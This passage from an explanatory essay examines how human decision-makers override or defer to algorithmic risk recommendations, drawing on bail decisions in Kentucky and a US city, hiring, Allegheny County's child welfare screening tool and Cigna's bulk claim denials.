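The model implies that Kentucky's reform should have made decisions worse. A reviewer who already has a full risk score gains no information from an added recommendation, so it can only distort her choice. But this assumes that she and the designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree, McLaughlin and Spiess note, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions.

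There is good reason to expect disagreement over bail because, as McKay explains, a judge's mistake is visible only when she is lenient and something goes wrong. Suppose society considers a wrongful release three times as bad as a needless jailing, as in the table, but the judge fears criticism so much that she treats it as nine times as bad. She will accept a risk of only 10%, when society would want her to accept 25%. If following a recommendation shields her from enough criticism to lower that ratio from nine to three, she will accept exactly 25%. If it lowers the ratio to one, she will accept 50%. Protection from blame can therefore correct a judge's excessive caution, but it can also make her too lenient.

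It's unclear which of these happened in Kentucky. Albright measured the bail judges set, not whether defendants later returned to court or committed crimes, so her results don't show that decisions improved. She cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that following an algorithm's predictions could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. But that gain comes from choosing more accurately whom to jail, and the estimate doesn't settle how many people judges should jail.

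The effect also faded, so if protection from blame caused it, that protection did not change judges' behaviour for long. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who published a study of the reform in 2018, found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after it began. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020). Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cover little of this decline. Kentucky also replaced its checklist in July 2013, which makes the cause of the decline harder to identify. Judges may have found the legislature's protection weaker than they expected, or they may have returned to old habits because overriding took only a few words.

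It is reasonable to shift some of the blame to the legislature for choices it made. It decided that moderate risk was low enough for release, and voters can hold it accountable for that. But it cannot answer for facts that only the judge heard, such as a defendant's threat against a witness. If a judge is also protected from blame when she ignores those facts, she has less reason to act on them. Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. A court could also ask judges who follow the recommendation to state that they heard nothing that weighed against it, though on a call lasting a few minutes, judges could soon start reciting this by rote.

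## When overrides improve decisions: bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

Kentucky's records show that judges responded to a recommendation, but not whether their decisions improved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures decision quality in a large US city where bail judges can override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and about 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) reports the same shares, and the 2023 working paper gives the detail behind them.

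### The recommendations and the overrides

The city's pretrial agency scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. The algorithm recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for rearrest and releasing everyone else, often on the condition that they check in by phone or in person. Judges can override it for any reason. The report they receive on each defendant also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the charges, whether the defendant has a phone, and warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

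The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, harsh overrides (3,784) still outnumbered lenient ones (3,142).

Some of these overrides may not have been intended. The researchers count a defendant as released if he paid money bail and as detained if he could not. Of the defendants who got out despite a recommendation to detain them, 82% had money bail. If a judge set a high bail to keep someone in jail and his family found the money, the case counts as a lenient override.

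### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A judge can disagree with the algorithm about how many people to release or about which people are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests whether she predicts misconduct better than the algorithm.

Suppose several judges each see the same 1,000 defendants, of whom 150 would miss court or be rearrested if released. The 700 people the algorithm ranks as safest include 70 of the 150, the next 200 include 40, and the riskiest 100 include the other 40. The algorithm recommends releasing the safest 900, of whom 110, or 12.2%, would miss court or be rearrested.

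| Judge | Number released | Cases of misconduct | Misconduct rate | Algorithm's rate if it released the same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 77 | 11% | 10% |
| B | 900 | 99 | 11% | 12.2% |
| C | 700 | 70 | 10% | 10% |

Of Judges A and B, only Judge B predicts misconduct better than the algorithm, though both have the same misconduct rate, which is lower than the algorithm's 12.2%. Judge B released as many people as the algorithm recommended, with 11 fewer cases of misconduct. Judge A detained 300 people, and there would have been seven fewer cases if the algorithm had detained the 300 it ranked as riskiest. Judge C agrees with the algorithm about who is risky but is stricter, so she overrides 200 recommendations without predicting any better or worse.

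Random release is another benchmark. If a court chose at random whom to release, the misconduct rate would be about 15%, however many people it released. A judge with a rate of 16% therefore does worse than random selection.

This method treats Judge C's strictness as neutral, although her 200 overrides jail 160 people who would have behaved in order to stop 40 who would not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which Kentucky's legislature also had to decide when it chose a cut-off.

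### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the example we know what all 1,000 defendants would have done. A real court finds out only about the people it releases, so nobody can directly calculate the misconduct rate of an algorithm that would have released some of the people a judge detained. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98%, if we assume every detained defendant would have behaved, to zero, if we assume every one would have committed misconduct.

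The researchers could narrow this down because the court rotates its judges. People arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on duty, so after accounting for the shift, different judges should see similar defendants on average. If one judge released everyone below a given risk score, her results would show how that whole group behaves after release, including people other judges would detain.

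The researchers could estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant were released, even without a judge who released everyone. They plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They then repeated this with other cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate that would result from following the algorithm at each judge's own release rate.

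### How the judges did

At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. After allowing for luck in individual records, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random selection.

The city would also have done better by following the recommendations exactly as issued. It would have released 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. The judges released 83%, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct.

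The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with a lottery. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stays between 76% and 98% under different methods and definitions of misconduct. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, assumed that everyone she detained would have committed misconduct, and still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But the share who did worse than a lottery ranges from 20%, when only missed court dates count as misconduct, to 92%.

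If 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct and the average for all defendants is 14.7%, as the lottery result implies, then only about 9% of the detained would have done so had they been released. Judges would have been detaining safer people than they released, even though many of the detained had the highest risk score. But sampling error alone could put the rate for the detained as high as about 20%, in which case the average judge did slightly better than a lottery.

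### What the better judges did differently

The researchers classed judges as "high-skill" if their estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group includes more than the 10% who beat it. The high-skill judges handled 21% of cases. On average, their misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts it uses, such as prior arrests. The researchers built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their group, while the worse judges got worse results than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

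The worse judges were 9.1 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, compared with 3.3 points for the better judges. An out-of-state address does little to predict misconduct. The worse judges were also more willing to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, which do predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race, though differences in such a small group are uncertain.

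The better judges were also 9.9 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges may have gotten better results by improving how defendants behaved after release rather than by predicting more accurately whom to release. Money bail instead affects who gets out, because release then depends partly on whether the defendant can pay.

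The worse judges also reacted to crimes unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Judges sometimes heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a chart showing the worse judges' rate down about 12 points by the second shift.

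These extra detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct among the people released, so judges don't seem to have picked out riskier defendants. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The contrast between better and worse judges is less certain (p = 0.064).

### Overrides in hiring and forecasting

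Research on hiring also found that overrides tended to make decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and gave recruiters a green (best), yellow or red (worst) score for each. A recruiter made an "exception" by hiring an applicant while one with a better score went unhired. On average, recruiters made 22% of the possible exceptions.

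The test seems to have been useful, because workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. But recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. In the firms that recorded output, these hires showed no sign of being more productive.

Hiring also has a missing-data problem, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly solved it by following applicants whom recruiters passed over at first but hired in a later month. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down.

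The better bail judges overrode recommendations as often as the worse ones, so frequent overriding was not the warning sign it had been in hiring. An organisation therefore can't assume that the reviewers who override most make the worst decisions.

Reviewers may add little when they have only the information the system already uses. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, mostly students, predicted how US high school students ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each. Participants chose between predictions from a statistical model and predictions from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Of the participants, 108 had to accept the prediction they received, while the other 184 could change it.

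Letting participants change the predictions increased the share of choices that favoured the model from 66% to about 73%, but it also made the final predictions slightly less accurate. Across both sources of advice, the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of the predictions with the largest errors and 64% of the others, so they did not intervene mainly where the predictions were most wrong.

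In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova warn that human oversight is "not a silver bullet", but their test gave participants little chance to catch large errors. The model used the same nine facts that participants saw, so a large error often meant that the student was unlike others with a similar profile, which participants could not have seen on the screen. The better bail judges seem to have had an advantage over these participants, because the judges' reports contained relevant facts that the algorithm did not use.

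### Is misconduct the right measure?

Bail suits this kind of study because the city's law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When sentencing, judges can pursue several aims, so a judge who departs from a risk score may have a good reason that the score leaves out.

A single misconduct rate counts a missed court date the same as a violent crime, but some judges might accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crimes. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other measures. On violent rearrests, 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 91% did worse when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its estimated cost to society. Among defendants of equal risk, about a third of all judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. The more accurate judges tended to have the smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving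 up accuracy for racial fairness. Different priorities are therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although rearrests also depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

The harm done by detention is a bigger omission. Comparing judges at equal release rates doesn't show how many people should be in jail, and the paper's estimates suggest that this matters more than which people are detained. Using the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year, which the paper values at $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, with a gain of $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

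Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would also lower the misconduct rate, from 15.9% to 14.7%, though the number of cases would rise because more people would be free. If 9% of the additional people released committed misconduct, there would be about 170 more cases a year, costing roughly $1.6 million at the paper's average cost per case. The researchers deliberately use low cost estimates, for example by valuing violent crimes as assaults instead of murders, but the true costs would have to be more than 30 times higher to cancel the gain.

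### Choosing who may override

If a tenth of the judges can beat the algorithm, a court might want to let only those judges override it, but they would be hard to identify in advance. Experience, party affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not reliably predict which judges would beat it. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to do so, but the standard error is 12 points, and it would be unfair to assess individual judges by their previous job.

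A judge's past results are a better guide to her later performance. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who appeared one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half. So skill persists to some extent, but detecting it in one judge takes many cases. The judges averaged about 610 cases each. A judge who releases 500 people and has a true misconduct rate of 16% could easily record a rate between 13% and 19% by chance. The average gap between judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points, and the researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. The city has also updated its algorithm several times, so a judge who beat one version might not beat the next.

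Angelova and colleagues suggest two ways to improve decisions without ranking judges. The algorithm could include the facts that better judges use, and judges could get regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. But that feedback could make judges too cautious, because it would never show them the people they had jailed unnecessarily.

### What restricting overrides would do to accountability

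If most judges lost the power to override, misconduct would probably fall, but responsibility for their bail decisions would shift to whoever chose the algorithm and its cut-off. A defendant would need someone else with the authority to reconsider his case, especially if his score was wrong, as some were in Allegheny County's child welfare screening.

Restricting only the weaker judges would also let the shift determine whether anyone at a defendant's hearing could depart from the algorithm, because defendants get whichever judge is on duty. Luck already matters a great deal, since individual judges' release rates range from just above 70% to over 95%. But it is harder to justify a rule that gives two defendants with the same facts different chances to have those facts considered.

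A milder rule would require a second judge to approve any decision to detain someone the algorithm recommended releasing. This would cover 55% of overrides, including the kind that became more common after unrelated violent crimes. Judges could still be more lenient than the algorithm without a second judge's approval. The study doesn't estimate the effects of harsh and lenient overrides separately, so how much such a rule would help is unknown from its results.

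Courts could instead leave judges free to override and rely on public scrutiny to discipline them, but answering to voters can make judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges may have wanted protection from blame, as Albright suggested of judges in Kentucky, except that here this favoured detention.

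## Preset choices and a supervisor's approval: child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, already has something like the second approval suggested above for bail judges. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a program scores the case and, for the highest and lowest scores, preselects a decision. Only a supervisor can change that selection.

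### From a phone call to a preset choice

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern problems such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline because two sisters, aged 5 and 9, keep coming to school hungry. A call screener takes the details, works out who lives in the household and checks their names against county records. She then runs the tool, which uses those records to estimate, for each girl, the risk that a judge will order her removal from home within two years. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the higher-scoring girl's result. She recommends whether to investigate, and her supervisor decides.

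The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives these rules for what appears on the screen:

| Highest score | Children's ages | Display | Preset choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
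| Any other combination | Any | The score | None |

If either sister scores 18, the system selects an investigation. If the higher score is 12, the screener sees only the number, because one girl is only 5. If the girls were 7 and 9, the system would select no investigation for the same score. The tool always makes a prediction about both girls, but it recommends an action only in some cases.

The cut-offs have changed before. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that until October 2019 the low-risk protocol covered only scores up to 10 and families whose children were all at least 12. It also describes the high-risk protocol as covering children aged 16 and under, not just those under 16. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool as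 still in use in October 2026 but gave no cut-offs, so it doesn't confirm that the 2024 rules still apply.

Under either protocol, staff see a label instead of the score. Those who see "high-risk protocol" can't tell an 18 from a 20, although that difference could help them judge whether an override is a close call.

### What it takes to disagree

Before the tool, screeners mainly collected information for supervisors. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that screeners now also recommend a decision, while supervisors remain responsible for the final one. Staff sometimes visit a home first, but they always then decide whether to investigate. Because there are only two options, rejecting the preset choice also means overriding it.

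A supervisor who agrees with the high-risk protocol does not have to explain why. To close the case instead, the supervisor has to change the selection and justify the change in writing, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county also reviews these overrides.

A small burden like this can change decisions. Suppose a supervisor considers missing a child in danger nine times as bad as a needless investigation. She should then investigate whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. Suppose she also considers the effort and exposure to criticism from overriding either protocol 0.3 times as bad as a needless investigation. If the preset is the high-risk protocol, she will let investigations go ahead whenever the chance is above 7%. If it is the low-risk protocol, she will investigate only above 13%. A family with an 8% or a 12%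 chance could get either decision, depending on the preset.

The county had reason to want this pressure. The researchers who built the tool found that staff had been investigating 48% of the cases that the model rated lowest-risk, although only 1% of those investigations led to a child being placed in care within two years. Staff had also closed about one in four of the cases rated highest-risk.

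Requiring a supervisor's approval spreads responsibility across two people. If a child comes to harm after staff close a flagged case, the screener can say that the supervisor made the decision, and the supervisor can say that she relied on the screener's account of the call. The supervisor's review adds more if she judges the case afresh. If each would miss a dangerous case 30% of the time and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 9% of the time. If the supervisor always accepts the screener's view, the figure stays at 30% even though two people have approved the decision.

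A preset choice can affect a report only once someone processes it. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led screeners to sort reports into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. No manager had reported the problem, and the department found it partly by luck. It then began monitoring how long each step took.

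The county had a true no-response rule at a later stage. Until March 2019, if an investigation reached its 60th day without a decision, the county automatically opened a case for the family. After a change in state policy, the county opened no case if day 60 arrived without a decision. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that the share of families accepted for services dropped noticeably at first.

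### How often supervisors followed the preset choice

In the first version of the tool, the high-risk preset was labelled a "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could override it. The department reports that supervisors followed it in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports 66% for a slightly earlier period. The department's 2024 review cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins, implying that they followed about 75%.

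| Source | Period | Cases counted | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | December 2016 – November 2018 | Reports marked for automatic investigation | 61% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 – December 2017 | Flagged reports, leaving out open investigations and those the law required | 66% |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Not given in the 2024 review | "Mandatory" decisions | About 75% |
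| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | October 2019 – October 2020 | Children under the high-risk protocol | 82% |

Different periods and exclusions could explain the gap between 61% and 66%, though they are less likely to explain the 75%. The 2018 study must have used early data, but the department's figure for the tool's first full year is 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues may have covered only the first few months, or counted only cases where a supervisor reversed someone else's choice. The 2024 review gives no period or definition, so the difference is unresolved.

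The 82% comes from the second version of the tool and a different way of counting. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted each child separately and grouped reports made within 14 days of each other. If staff investigated any report in a group, they counted the whole group as investigated. The rise from 61% to 82% is therefore not reliable evidence that staff became more obedient.

Staff would have investigated many of the same families without the preset, so these figures don't measure how many decisions it changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which reports from before the tool would have met the cut-off for a flag. Staff had investigated 58% of those reports, and they investigated 71% of similar reports once the tool was in use. In 2019 the department judged that its presets had produced only "minimal additional concurrence" with the model.

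The department explained that many flagged children were teenagers or other older children whose problems staff did not see as abuse or neglect. The tool gave them high scores because of their long histories with child welfare and other services, and hospital records confirmed that such children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. So the high scores could be accurate even if staff were right that a neglect investigation was a poor response. The department suggested offering these young people support outside the child protection system. With that option, a supervisor could replace the recommended action rather than only refuse it.

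The later data suggest a stronger effect. After adjusting for differences between families, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the chance of an investigation rose by 21 percentage points for children under the high-risk protocol, compared with the period before the county used any tool. For children with high scores but no preset, it fell by about one point. Staff saw a result from the tool for both groups, so the preset probably accounts for some of the difference. But staff may also pay more attention to the most extreme scores even without a preset, and the comparison spans three years of other policy changes and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

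The supervisors who still overrode the high-risk protocol seem to have chosen fairly safe cases. Courts removed 2.8% of the high-risk children whose reports they closed from home within 180 days, down from 7.1% of comparable children before the tool. Removals also fell among high-risk children whom the county did investigate, from 12.4% to 9.3%, so better screening is unlikely to explain the whole drop among children whose reports were closed.

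### When the tool displayed the wrong score

During the tool's first months, a fault gave some cases the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for some facts about a family, such as earlier contact with child welfare, even when the records held a different value. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some wrongly added or removed a flag on a case. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared staff's decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

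Staff decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11–15, staff sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, but about 30% of the others. The investigators, who never see the score, then opened or continued a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. When a report should have carried a flag, staff were about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever score the tool displayed, even if it had understated the risk by more than 12 points.

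Staff were less successful at rejecting false alarms. They rejected wrong flags more often than right ones, but still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway, since a corrected score just below the cut-off is still high. The data can't separate those cases from ones where staff investigated because of the flag or the extra work of removing it.

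The staff had two advantages. They could look up the records from which the tool had drawn the wrong values, and they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

"Correct" here means the score the tool should have displayed, which may be a poor guide to the danger a child faces. Some scores also changed because staff updated records as cases developed, for instance by naming a different person as the suspected perpetrator. If investigations produced some of those updates, the recalculated scores would partly reflect the decision to investigate, and staff would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates mattered less than the database fault.

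In a February 2017 survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. But according to the department's 2024 review, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found in interviews that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback.

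The screeners in those interviews didn't know which facts the tool used or how much weight it gave them. Some reran it with slightly different information to find out. They decided whether to trust a score by piecing together what had happened in the family, which is sensible when the caller has told them something that isn't in the records. But a screener who doesn't know what the score already includes can easily count a family's history twice, once in the score and again in her own judgement.

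### Trials of access to a score

Comparing Allegheny's decisions before and after 2016 can't show clearly whether the tool improved them, because too much else changed. Two randomised trials in other counties offer better evidence on decision quality, but they tested the effect of access to a score, not of a preset choice or of requiring a supervisor to approve overrides.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied 4,681 reports in Larimer County, Colorado. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group.

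The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them some of the reading about a family's past, so they paid more attention to recent changes. Another visit may do little for a family with a long record, but a new partner in the home may be a good reason to visit.

This finding casts some doubt on Allegheny's high-risk preset, which directs investigations towards high scores. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the Colorado teams had been forced to investigate every family above a cut-off, and concluded that the teams' own choices were probably better. They did not test such a policy, and Allegheny's preset is weaker than a mandatory rule because supervisors often override it. Still, their estimate suggests that a higher rate of agreement with the tool is a poor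 target.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the other trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County used scores to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but neighbours and teachers also can't report maltreatment at home once a child is in foster care. Later reports are therefore a less direct measure of safety than hospital admissions.

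The scores helped in both counties. In Northampton they led to more intervention for the highest-risk children, and in Larimer they changed which families got a visit at any given level of risk. But access to a score may change little, as in Douglas County, Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of discussions about 207 reports there, where some teams could see a score. They found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often attributed the disagreement to the tool's emphasis on old records.

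To test the preset itself, researchers would have to show everyone the same score and select an answer in advance for only some cases. Comparing Allegheny families who scored 17 with those who scored 18, much as Albright compared cases around Kentucky's cut-off, would be less conclusive because the display also changes from a number to a warning at 18.

### Racial disparities and surveillance

Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of its reports involve a Black child. The tool does not use race, but it uses records that differ by race, such as time in jail. Up to the end of 2017, it gave scores of 15–20 to 47% of Black children and 39% of white children. Critics fear that because these records reflect past unequal treatment, the tool will lead to more of it.

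The strongest evidence against this comes from comparing families with similar scores. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that before the tool, staff were 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same underlying score. The tool cut this gap by about 3 points, and cut the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or roughly half. The changes were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the preset usually applied. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who had a separate contract to evaluate it, found that the gap disappeared among children under the high-risk protocol.

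The racial gap in investigations of high-risk children disappeared because the county investigated more families of both races. After adjustment, the chance of an investigation rose from 59% to 78% for high-risk Black children and from 52% to 78% for high-risk white children. That is an improvement for someone who mainly objects to unequal treatment, but not for someone who thinks the county already investigates too many families. The low-risk protocol, however, was associated with fewer investigations for both groups.

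The studies disagree about the overall gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it shrank by 3.3 points from a starting level of 11. But in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's report, the unadjusted gap doubled from 6.7 points to 13.5, because the county went from investigating 49% of reported Black children to 57%, while the rate for white children rose by only one point. Both results could be right, since the studies cover different years and count cases differently. The period Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied also came after a new rule to investigate most new reports about families who already had an open case. Their figures show how the overall gap can widen even when children at the same level of risk are treated equally. If Black children are more likely to have high scores, tying investigations more closely to scores raises their share of investigations.

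The trials add little evidence about racial disparities. Grimon and Mills found fewer investigations of Black children with low scores, but only 4% of the children in their study were Black. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened the disparities.

The fairness of the gap between groups depends partly on whether the score measures danger or just the county's past practice. The child welfare system and a court decide whether to remove a child from home, so a model trained on removals may predict which children officials tend to separate from their parents. The department replies that a judge decides, with lawyers for all sides, and that scores also correlate with injuries recorded by hospitals. Children with a score of 20 were about 21 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to be hospitalised for self-inflicted injury or suicide. This supports the claim that high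 scores indicate danger, but doesn't show that the score is equally accurate for every group.

In discussion groups described in the 2024 review, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) heard from 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Many thought that such tools extended the monitoring of families and made agencies more punitive, and that the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The department answers that some of these complaints were about child welfare in general and that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps.

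That evidence doesn't resolve the complaint about monitoring. The total number of investigations has changed little, but the tool still routinely uses records created when people sought help or came into contact with the state. The first version used records of publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, so it had less data on parents who paid for treatment privately. The second version dropped most of those records and all data on public benefits. The department gave technical reasons for this, such as changes in how the data arrived, and did not cite families' objections.

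## Signing off denials in bulk: health insurance claims in the United States

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, have approved batches of computer recommendations to refuse payment for patients' treatment, whereas Allegheny County's supervisors decide about one family at a time. Cigna's denials carry a doctor's signature, but patients suing the company argue that no doctor made the decisions.

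### From a mismatched code to a denial letter

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, led the team that built it. The team listed certain tests and treatments and the illnesses that justify each.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna used the list. After treating a patient, the provider sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the two match on the list, the software pays the claim. If they don't, it marks the claim for denial and sends it with others to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The director signs the whole group electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Each patient then gets a letter saying that the treatment was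 not medically necessary.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters after his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test to find out whether a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed that it was. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

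This case doesn't show that the software made a mistake. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that ProPublica's article omits the diagnosis codes Cigna received. If the bill carried the wrong code, the software may have applied the list correctly and still rejected the claim for a test the patient needed. A doctor who opened the file might have noticed the error.

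Opening files is expensive, however. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Individual reviews at $200 each would have cost $3.6 million, so these denials saved money only if nobody reviewed them individually.

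### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim limits how many claims could have had a careful review. At most 2% can have taken a minute or longer, because those alone would have used up all the recorded time. Review times could still have varied widely. A doctor who spent 0.2 seconds on each of 990 claims and 100 seconds on each of another ten would also average 1.2 seconds.

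The number of claims per doctor also suggests that reviews were brief, without relying on Cigna's timing. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

If the documents are accurate, these figures are strong evidence that doctors did not read most of the files. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong. A glance may be enough if a treatment is useful only for certain illnesses and the diagnosis code is correct. The doctors who approved the list may also have thought hard about it, in which case they applied medical judgement to the rule, though not to each case.

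### Cigna's account

Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment. It covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If that rate held in the two months ProPublica examined, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims, with 4.7 million paid without delay. The company adds that nobody is refused care, because the check happens after treatment, and that providers can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that providers in its network should not bill patients for these denials, that the savings go to its clients and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

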